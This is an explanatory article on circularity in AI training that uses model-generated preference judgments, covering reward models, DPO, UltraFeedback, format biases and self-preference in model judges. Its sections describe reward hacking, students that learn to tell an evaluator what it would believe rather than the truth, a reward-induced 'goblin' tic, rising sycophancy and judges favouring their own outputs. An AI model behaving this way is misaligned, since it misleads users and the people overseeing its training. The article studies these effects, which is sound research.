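# Circularity in AI Training on Simulated Human Preferences

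## How model-made judgments enter training and when the process is circular

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, its developer steers it toward answers that people would find helpful, true and harmless, which requires judging its answers. At first, paid human annotators did most of the judging. Since the early 2020s, developers have handed more and more of it to language models, whose judgments are used in place of a person's. Training that relies on these simulated human preferences becomes circular when the models supplying the judgments are themselves products of the training those judgments are meant to guide.

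Suppose one model writes two answers to a question about a skin rash, and another model, prompted to act as judge, picks the longer and more confident one. The developer trains a new model on many thousands of such picks, and it learns to write long, confident answers. Six months later, this new model is the company's best, so it takes over the judging, and its picks train the next model. If the original judge was wrong to favor confidence, its error has now shaped the judge that replaced it, and no dermatologist or person with a rash has judged any of the answers.

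### From a verdict to a trained model

Preference training uses labels, each of which records that a judge rated one of two or more answers to the same prompt above the rest. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The label is only relative, so a wrong answer can still win if the others are worse. Some annotators also mark how strongly they prefer an answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training.

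To turn wins and losses into numbers, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The chance that the judge prefers A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The chance is 55% when A's reward is higher by 0.2, 73% when it is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. A reward model is a network trained on preference labels to score answers so that the gaps between scores match the recorded wins as closely as possible. It can then score answers that no judge has seen.

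Reinforcement learning puts the score to work. The model in training, or student, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this would drive the student toward whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training pushes up the average of

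r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

where p is the probability that the student now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets how tight the leash is.

The ideal student, which solves this objective exactly, gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β). Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and the judge prefers A 55% of the time, a reward gap of 0.2. If β is 1, the ideal student also picks A 55% of the time. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the gap is multiplied by ten and the student picks A 88% of the time. A slight bias in the judge can therefore become a strong bias in the student in a single round of training, before the process becomes circular.

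Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training model judges, calls it a simplified alternative because it needs no explicit reward model. DPO rearranges the solution above to express the rewards in terms of the ideal probabilities, so r(answer) equals β × log(p/p₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap, which leaves the chance of each label written in terms of the student's own probabilities. The developer can therefore adjust the student directly until the recorded wins become likely.

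DPO removes the reward model but still needs a judge to supply preference labels, and a physician's labels enter the formula in the same way as a language model's. A model judge can supply these labels, score answers directly during reinforcement learning, or select the answers that a student model learns to reproduce in supervised fine-tuning.

Cost explains much of the shift to model-made judgments. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of labels probably never reach a final model. Many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model. The leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and models.

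### What counts as circular

A training process is circular when the judgments it uses as a standard causally depend on the faults they are meant to correct. The standard is whatever the training treats as right, including labels, scores and example answers to imitate. The test is whether the standard would have been different if the model being trained, or the models it descends from, had a different fault. If so, the standard may have been shaped by the fault, and a good score is weaker evidence that the fault is gone.

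Whether preference labels and scores are circular depends on whether the student model or its ancestors influenced the rule by which the judge would rank any given pair of answers. Nearly all preference labels depend on the student in a trivial way, because the student wrote the answers. Developers even aim for this, and Lambert describes labels on answers from the current family of models as particularly important for effective training. This dependence alone does not make the process circular. A teacher's marks also depend on the pupils' essays, but the marking would be circular if the essays had changed the teacher's idea of a good essay.

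Judgments can depend on a process's earlier outputs to different degrees. A process can take in fresh human labels at every generation (one full pass of producing answers, judging them and training on the judgments) and still be partly circular. In the extreme case, a closed loop, the judgments depend on earlier outputs of the same process and nothing independent comes in. Circular judgments can still be right, and independence doesn't guarantee good judgment, but a circular process gives no reason to expect that anything will contradict its mistakes.

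*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses a broader definition. It calls the use of a model judge circular because the judge and the model being judged are the same type of system, so the verdict is no better justified than the output it certifies unless the system explicitly marks the two as different types of claim. This argument concerns justification and is a fair warning against treating a model's approval as proof, but it is too broad to define circular training. By the same reasoning, a human examiner could not mark a human candidate. The definition also fails to distinguish a judge whose errors feed back into its own later judgments from one whose errors do not, and these cases need different remedies.

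### Three routes back into training

Under the causal definition, loops differ by the route that the judgment takes back into training. The shortest is the in-run loop, where the judge changes while the student trains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a pure case, in which the network that writes the answers also grades them. DeepSeek uses this method for tasks that no simple rule or test can check, in place of the usual separate reward model trained on many human labels. The network grades answers against rubrics, or written lists of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its writing and grading together. According to the report, this makes scoring very robust with only a minimal set of human annotations. Every update that alters how the model writes can also alter how it grades, so the rubrics and those few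 annotations are the only remaining outside standard.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) tested self-judging on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and compared the results with those from larger judges, including one from the 30-billion-parameter class. Across four benchmarks, two of them medical, the self-judged student did only marginally worse than the students with larger judges, and in places matched them. This gives developers a strong reason to use self-judging, since the judge is free and already loaded. But the study compared only model judges, so it doesn't show how the students would have fared with human judges.

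In the successor loop, one model's judgments help train the next model, which may then judge responses itself. At least one leading developer has openly described this process. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the character and values it wants them to have. In the accompanying statement, Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to make training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and that all of this data can be used to train future versions of Claude. The constitution's text is largely outside the loop because people wrote it, though Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for comments. But Claude interprets the text in each case. Anthropic does not give the share of rankings that come from Claude, and it says only that the data can be used in training, not that it is.

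OpenAI has been vaguer about the role models play in its training. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Supervising could mean ranking answers or watching the run for faults. Only ranking answers would put model judgments into the training signal.

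The longest route is the user loop, which passes through the people who use the models. Chat services ask users to choose between two answers or click a thumb up or down, and Lambert notes that whether a company trains on these responses or uses them only for measurement varies by application. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure about its open Gemma 4 models, confirms that the company also trains AI models on data such as users' chats with its Gemini apps. If months of reading Gemini's answers have changed what a user asks for and approves of, some of the human input Google collects began as model output. The same document lists Google's Gemini 3 models as a source of synthetic data for Gemma 4 but does not mention rankings.

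### Hard cases

Training against a frozen judge from another company is not circular, because the student has no effect on the judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses DeepSeek of something close to this. It describes a campaign of over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, in some of which Claude graded answers against rubrics and so served as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. If the account is right, DeepSeek imported Claude's preferences, including its mistakes, but a DeepSeek model that learns one of those mistakes does not change Claude.

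*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same one-way structure in a controlled experiment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b supplies preference labels, those labels train smaller judges, and the judges train student models. This is the rash example without its final step, because gpt-oss-120b never changes. Both the judges and the students are also evaluated against gpt-oss-120b. That is sensible for testing how well a judge passes on a known standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard matches anything a person would want.

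Freezing a judge stops the student from influencing it afterward but does not undo earlier influence. The judge may have learned from web pages that the student's predecessors wrote, and when the developer replaces it with next year's version, that version may have learned from the student itself. Judge and student may also descend from a common ancestor. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models trained on another model's output keep detectable traces of it, so two models may agree because of what they inherited rather than because they reached the same judgment independently. Whether such a pair is circular depends on what the judge is meant to correct. The judge is independent when the error is the student's alone, but if both models inherited a bad habit from the ancestor, the judge tolerates the habit for the same reason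 the student has it, and is as useless for correcting it as a circular judge would be.

A human annotator who reads model text all day can also produce circular labels. The test is whether she would label differently today if the models had written differently over the past two years. She may have come to see tidy headings and a reassuring tone as the normal look of a competent answer. To that extent, the models helped shape her standard and her labels are circular. The dependence is unlikely to be total, because she also knows things from her life outside work and can, for example, recognize a wrong answer about her own town.

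Unit tests reduce circularity because their results don't depend on the model judge's opinion. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A reward based on an outside check like this is called a verifiable reward. Some developers use verifiable rewards to correct a model judge. The Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, describes a model that ranks its own answers while results on checkable tasks keep updating its judging. This breaks the circle for code, provided that no model from the student's model family wrote the tests. It doesn't show that the same judge is reliable on condolence letters, which can't be checked by running a test.

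### Reward hacking and model collapse

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a score, and it can happen without circularity. If a fixed rule rewards every extra word, students will learn to ramble. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), on the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the evaluator cannot check, proves a general version of this. It considers a fixed, honest evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the student can learn to predict, then every student that stays capable when conditions change becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would believe instead of the true one. Training may also produce a simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere.

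After reward hacking, the score no longer reflects the intended standard, and anyone who still holds that standard can see the mismatch by reading the answers. But in a circular process, the standard itself may have shifted along with the student, so checking the student against the judge again won't reveal a problem, no matter how far both have shifted. This is one way that drift, a growing gap between what the training signal rewards and what people value, can occur without a visible fall in the score.

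Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when models train on model output, an effect that Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024. It doesn't require a judge. Rare words and unusual views appear less often in a finite sample of model text, so the next model sees fewer of them, and the loss continues with each new model. Developers can guard against collapse and still have circular judgment. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, describes filtering mass-produced, auto-generated pages out of the web text for pre-training to reduce the risk of collapse, then using the model itself for grading in post-training. The filter protects variety in the training text but doesn't affect what the model rewards when it grades.

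In real systems, these problems reinforce one another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows an odd habit across several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". So far, this describes a flawed reward, and OpenAI does not say whether a model judge produced the scores.

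The process became circular when answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, so later training taught the model to imitate the tic. Mentions of goblins also rose during training in samples without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in the setting where they had been rewarded. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never shipped with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep them out.

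## Open preference datasets labeled by one model

OpenAI's goblins appeared only in that company's models. The labels in an open preference dataset can affect models from many groups, because anyone can download them and many groups train on the same few datasets. In some of the most popular datasets, one language model made every comparison. This is single-source labeling, in which one judge supplies all the preference labels using one set of instructions.

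Human annotators have biases too, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel. Suppose half of a team adds 0.4 to the reward of any answer with a bulleted list, and the other half subtracts 0.4. Between otherwise equal answers, the team prefers the one with the list half the time, and the reward model learns that lists don't matter. If a single judge that adds 0.4 for lists does all the labeling, it prefers the answer with the list 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal student described earlier would then choose the list 98% of the time.

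Collecting more labels from the same judge over many prompts averages out its random errors but not its tastes, which recur in every label. Each judge's taste for lists, for example, can be modeled as the sum of a part that all judges share and a personal part with variance σ². Averaging over n independent judges cuts the variance of the personal part to σ²/n, but a model that labels a million pairs still counts as n = 1. Even a large human team doesn't reduce the shared part. If nearly everyone is too easily impressed by long answers, the team's labels will favor long answers too. The harm from single-source labeling therefore depends on how far the model's systematic tastes differ from those that people share.

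### How GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback

The best-known case is UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023. At the time, large companies could pay for human labels in bulk, but most open-source developers could not. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe using OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 itself and Google's Bard to small open models such as Pythia-12B. For each prompt, they picked four models at random, and each answered under a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or helpfulness. GPT-4 had also written most of these principles, working from human examples.

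GPT-4 then graded each of the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Written guidelines defined every grade, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for each one it assigned. Cui and colleagues had it grade all four answers together to keep its standard consistent.

In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average across the four grades is labeled as preferred. Four answers make up to six pairs, and the full dataset contains 340,025 pairs. Many developers use a smaller version with one pair per prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes one such version, UltraFeedback Binarized, in which the top-scoring answer is the chosen one and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. This leaves 61,100 pairs for training. The conversion discards the difference in scores, so an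 answer that averaged 4.75 gets the same label whether the rejected answer averaged 4.5 or 1.5.

Cui and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's judgments matched people's by giving 400 comparisons to three students, who could also declare a tie. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (55–58%). It matched the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. A version of the team's reward model, UltraRM, trained only on GPT-4's scores picked the same winner as people in 66.8% of comparisons, averaged over four human-labeled datasets.

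An average can make a judge look more accurate than it is, though. The same team used UltraRM to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model, then asked both GPT-4 and people to compare its answers with those of rival models. The average win rates were close, at 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from people. But on one set of prompts GPT-4 gave the model 57.1% and people gave it 68.1%, while on another GPT-4 gave it 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%. These errors largely canceled in the average. Some of this may be chance, since there were only 266 comparisons in all, but a student model trained on GPT-4's labels would be trained on the separate errors for each kind of prompt, not on their average.

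### What came after UltraFeedback

Zephyr-7B-β, an early open chat model, was trained on UltraFeedback's binarized pairs. UltraFeedback also became part of larger mixtures, including RLHFlow-Preference, a collection of 700,000 pairs used to train the reward model FsfairX (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *From Lists to Emojis*).

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used FsfairX to check UltraFeedback and four other open preference datasets. For UltraFeedback and three of the others, it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. They call FsfairX independent, but it had already trained on some of the labels it was checking, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent model's would be, though its disagreement is still informative. The rate was about the same for HelpSteer, which people labeled, so the mismatch isn't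 unique to GPT-4's labels, and some of it probably comes from pairs of nearly equal answers. Djuhera and colleagues then used the FsfairX scores to help select pairs from all five datasets for a new mixture, UltraMix. GPT-4's earlier judgments therefore influenced UltraMix both as labels and through the reward model used to filter them.

Other developers reused the method with different judges. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, adapted the UltraFeedback procedure for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ai2 switched to GPT-4.1 for a later model family, according to that family's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 chose the winners and losers for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs from the answers of 23 open models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*,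 Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) widened the pool to 30 open models from 12 families, kept the four criteria, and again used one large language model for all the grading. Their new way of choosing which two answers to compare matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labeled data.

Another 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs were labeled without a judge. In a method called delta learning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes every rejected one. The label assumes that the larger model's answer is better. These pairs rely on a single source even more than judge-labeled pairs do, because the student model learns whatever separates the two Qwen3 models, good or bad. One such difference is length, since larger models write longer answers. For the chat and multi-turn portions of its data, Ai2 kept only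 pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens (word fragments).

Results for such fixed pairs are mixed. When Melikidze and colleagues trained with DPO, the Qwen pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than any other method they tried. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a model. Reward models trained on the same pairs gained only 0.100 on a standard test, compared with 0.278 when trained on randomly chosen pairs labeled by a judge. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the lack of variety in data from only two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports several tests in which training on fixed Qwen3 pairs changed average benchmark scores by less than one percentage point.

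### Format preferences in people, GPT-4 and the dataset

The clearest evidence that one judge's preferences can differ from those of people involves formatting. Zhang and colleagues counted how often certain features appeared in preferred and unpreferred answers. They took human preferences from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. They took GPT-4's preferences from its labels in UltraFeedback and its verdicts on AlpacaEval, where it compared other models' answers with its own.

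| Share of preferred / unpreferred answers with the feature | People, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4, AlpacaEval | GPT-4, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 32.1% / 9.3% | 3.3% / 2.0% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 57.2% / 43.0% | 34.2% / 23.3% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 21.9% / 18.8% | 23.4% / 24.0% |

People and GPT-4 both tend to pick answers with bold text and lists, but GPT-4 does so more strongly on AlpacaEval, especially for bold text. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 favors emojis and links there, while people do not. In UltraFeedback, emojis appear in about 1% of both preferred and unpreferred answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading separate criteria kept GPT-4 focused on content, but the preferences for lists and longer answers are still stronger in UltraFeedback than in the human votes. Lists are more common in preferred answers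 than in unpreferred ones, by 11 percentage points in UltraFeedback and 7 in the human votes. Preferred answers are also 30% longer than unpreferred ones in UltraFeedback (203 words against 155), compared with 20% longer in the human votes.

Counts like these can't separate a preference for lists from a preference for the better models that happen to write them. A more controlled test compared answers with and without a given feature, using 200 answers per feature. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, favored answers with bold text 89.5% of the time, with links 87.3%, with emojis 86.8% and with lists 75.8%. The test had no human judges, so the comparison with human preferences still rests on the counts. All of these figures describe judges from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 or later models would choose.

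A preference for longer answers is less clearly a fault. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that GPT-4 mostly rewards the information in a long answer. When they pasted the same answer three times, it lost to the original more often than it won, and so did answers padded with unrelated detail. Answers to a request for detail beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Someone who wants a thorough explanation would often choose the same way, but people don't always want one. Length also accounts for part of the measured benefit of preference training. When Hu and colleagues compared answers only with reference answers of similar length, the advantage of DPO-trained models shrank but did not vanish.

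A reward model can learn a format preference from very little biased data. Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair in which either answer had one of the features they were tracking, which left 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these favored lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The 57.5% is surprising because no bold text remained in the data, and the reward model may have inherited the preference from the language model it started as. When they used this reward model to label answers for DPO, the model trained on those labels, which already used plenty of bold text and lists, used even more.

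### Whether the judge or the writers mattered more

GPT-4 supplied all of UltraFeedback's labels but only a small part of its answers, so a student model might be learning mainly from the models that wrote the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a 13-billion-parameter model, first comparing 14 preference datasets across 11 benchmarks. UltraFeedback gave the highest average score, 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training and 58.1 for the best human-labeled dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

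Ivison and colleagues then sorted the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middle and weak groups by the average grade GPT-4 had given them, and built 10,000 pairs from each group's answers. GPT-4 had given its own answers the highest average, which might reflect their quality or self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs. Which group wrote the answers made almost no difference to students, which averaged 57.3 after training on the strong group's answers, 58.1 on the middle group's and 57.5 on the weak group's. Ivison and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's choice of winners mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. This fits how preference training works, since a student learns from the difference between two answers, and two weak answers can differ usefully.

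The writers' strength mattered little in this experiment, but GPT-4 labeled all three groups, so the experiment didn't measure how much the judge mattered. A direct test would have different judges label the same pairs. The study's closest comparison uses two sets of labels from AlpacaFarm, a research project on simulated feedback. Training on the human-labeled pairs gave an average of 56.2, and training on about twice as many GPT-4-labeled pairs gave 56.9. This result is little evidence for or against using GPT-4 as the judge.

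UltraFeedback's high overall score is also partly circular, because it includes AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judges. But students did learn something useful from GPT-4's labels. The student's truthfulness score rose from 56.6 to 69.3 on a test graded by purpose-built classifiers, and the developers of this version of the dataset had removed that test's questions from it. If Ivison and colleagues are right about the source of the improvement, adding more models to write responses, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* does, will not dilute the judge's preferences.

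### Did the labels change what models stand for?

A judge that pushed every student toward its own view of abortion would be a much bigger problem than one that favored bold text. The best evidence is fairly reassuring. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models take on contested questions during training. Four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, went through supervised fine-tuning on WildChat or Alpaca, then preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. The preference stage used three algorithms: DPO; PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the frozen copy of the starting model.

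The researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics at intervals, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave these options within each topic. Two of them checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 answers and gave the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time.

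Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers early and by a large amount. WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model, while Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. Preference training then changed the answers much less, whether GPT-4 or people had supplied the labels. On UltraFeedback, DPO changed no probability by more than 0.13 on the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures. Their conclusion of "minimal to no value drift" fits the general pattern but is too strong for SimPO, which raised support for climate action by 0.27.

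They attributed the small effect to the preference pairs. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took much the same position and differed in wording, tone or length. To test this explanation, they had another Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and always labeled the same side as the winner. DPO on these pairs raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers won. When the opposing answers won, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. PPO still changed almost nothing, probably because its KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

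The study shows that UltraFeedback gave GPT-4 few chances to pass on political opinions. A dataset in which the judge chose between answers that disagreed might have quite different effects. The student model had learned the stances that survived preference training from text written by other models, not by people. ChatGPT wrote WildChat's answers, and much of their neutrality consists of refusals. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pre-training or models above 8 billion parameters. They also ran the preference stage only once, so the results can't show whether small shifts would add up over generations.

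Political stance may also be a poor predictor of other traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users at each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not reverse the increase. Training on the GPT-4.1-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the Qwen pairs alone.

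## Judges that favor their own outputs and relatives

GPT-4's high grades for its own answers in UltraFeedback could reflect either their quality or self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from elsewhere. Learning to write like those answers improves a student model if the grades reflect quality, but if they reflect self-preference, the student picks up GPT-4's habits whether or not they help anyone.

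### Measuring self-preference fairly

A fair test of whether models favor their own answers keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran this test on 620 questions that practicing US physicians had asked about patient care. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family each answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the average rank the other seven models gave those answers, and all eight models showed the effect.

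GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 positions. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Judged by simple win rates, Claude Opus 5 would have looked more biased, because it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors. But the other judges also ranked those answers near the top, at about 2.0, so its gap was only 0.97. That gap could hardly have been larger, since an answer that others rank second can rise only one place. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of competitors and would look unbiased by win rate, yet it placed them 0.32 positions higher than the other judges did.

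This design shows that judges depart from the consensus on their own answers, but not that they are wrong. A judge could detect a merit that the other seven miss, but it would be odd if all eight models did this, each for its own answers. A blinded review by physicians could settle the question, but it is still incomplete.

The same problem arises with model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open families compare answers by other models, including relatives. How much more each judge supported its own family than other families mostly reflected how good the family's answers were (the correlation was 0.95). By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges each favored their relatives by 7.6 percentage points.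 This effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers.

A fair test also has to account for hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong will often misjudge other answers to it too, so some of its votes for its own wrong answer are mistakes it would make whoever wrote that answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as for its own answer, it shows no self-preference. They applied this control to four earlier studies, mostly with older open models, and about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared.

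The remaining bias was substantial for some judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a right one, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

The control weakened the best-known early result the most. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more, which suggested that recognition might cause the bias. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries about 20 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. This removes much of the original support for the recognition theory, but it doesn't settle the question, because GPT-5, rather than people, decided which summaries were inferior.

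Familiarity is a better candidate explanation. Language models assign a probability to every piece of text, and Awuni and colleagues found that the judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a related model's answer as to a token of an unrelated model's. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, but this correlation can't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

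*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that involved no prose. Ten recent models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then graded one another's picks. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the picks, giving at least 81% of their ratings as one of two neighboring scores. But labeling a set of picks as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale compared with attributing it to another model, regardless of which model had made it. In the medical test, by contrast, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, perhaps because a model doesn't always know its own version name. Hiding names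 is still sensible, but it would have removed none of the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured.

Detailed rubrics don't reliably remove self-preference either. Ansari and colleagues found nearly the same gap with a rubric (1.22) as without one (1.26). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while Llama judges showed no strong effect. The bias was comparatively low for criteria a judge can verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions. However, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no self-preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers against a fixed rubric.

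### Preference leakage

A model barred from judging its own answers can still favor student models trained on its outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced that term for the inflated score a student gets from a judge related to the model that generated the student's training data. The judge and the data generator can be the same model, or one can be derived from the other by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs. They can also belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

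The measurement uses two models that each train a student and then judge both students. Suppose a student wins 60% of its comparisons according to the related judge and 40% according to the other judge. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the inflation is 20%. In general,

inflation = (related judge's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' inflations. In one comparison, GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 55.1% and Gemini 1.5 gave it 36.8%, for an inflation of 19.9%. Gemini 1.5 gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, for an inflation of 16.9%. The score was therefore 18.4%.

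The two students compete only with each other here, so a win for one is a loss for the other. The score therefore measures how far the two judges disagree in favor of their own students. It doesn't show which judge is biased, and a bias that both judges share doesn't affect the score.

Li and colleagues produced the students by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then fine-tuning separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. They used versions of the small models with no earlier instruction training, because that training might have carried another model's style. The students then answered questions from two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The table shows the average score across both.

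| Models that trained and judged the students | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the near-zero scores. They had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against these human verdicts, Gemini favored its own students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. A model with a more distinctive style may pass more of that style on to its students, and so find more to reward when it judges them. That would explain why both pairs with Gemini score high, but not quite why GPT-4o's bias disappears when Llama is the other judge. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences and favor the same student, which would produce a score near zero even if people disagreed with both. Llama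 also scored near zero when paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

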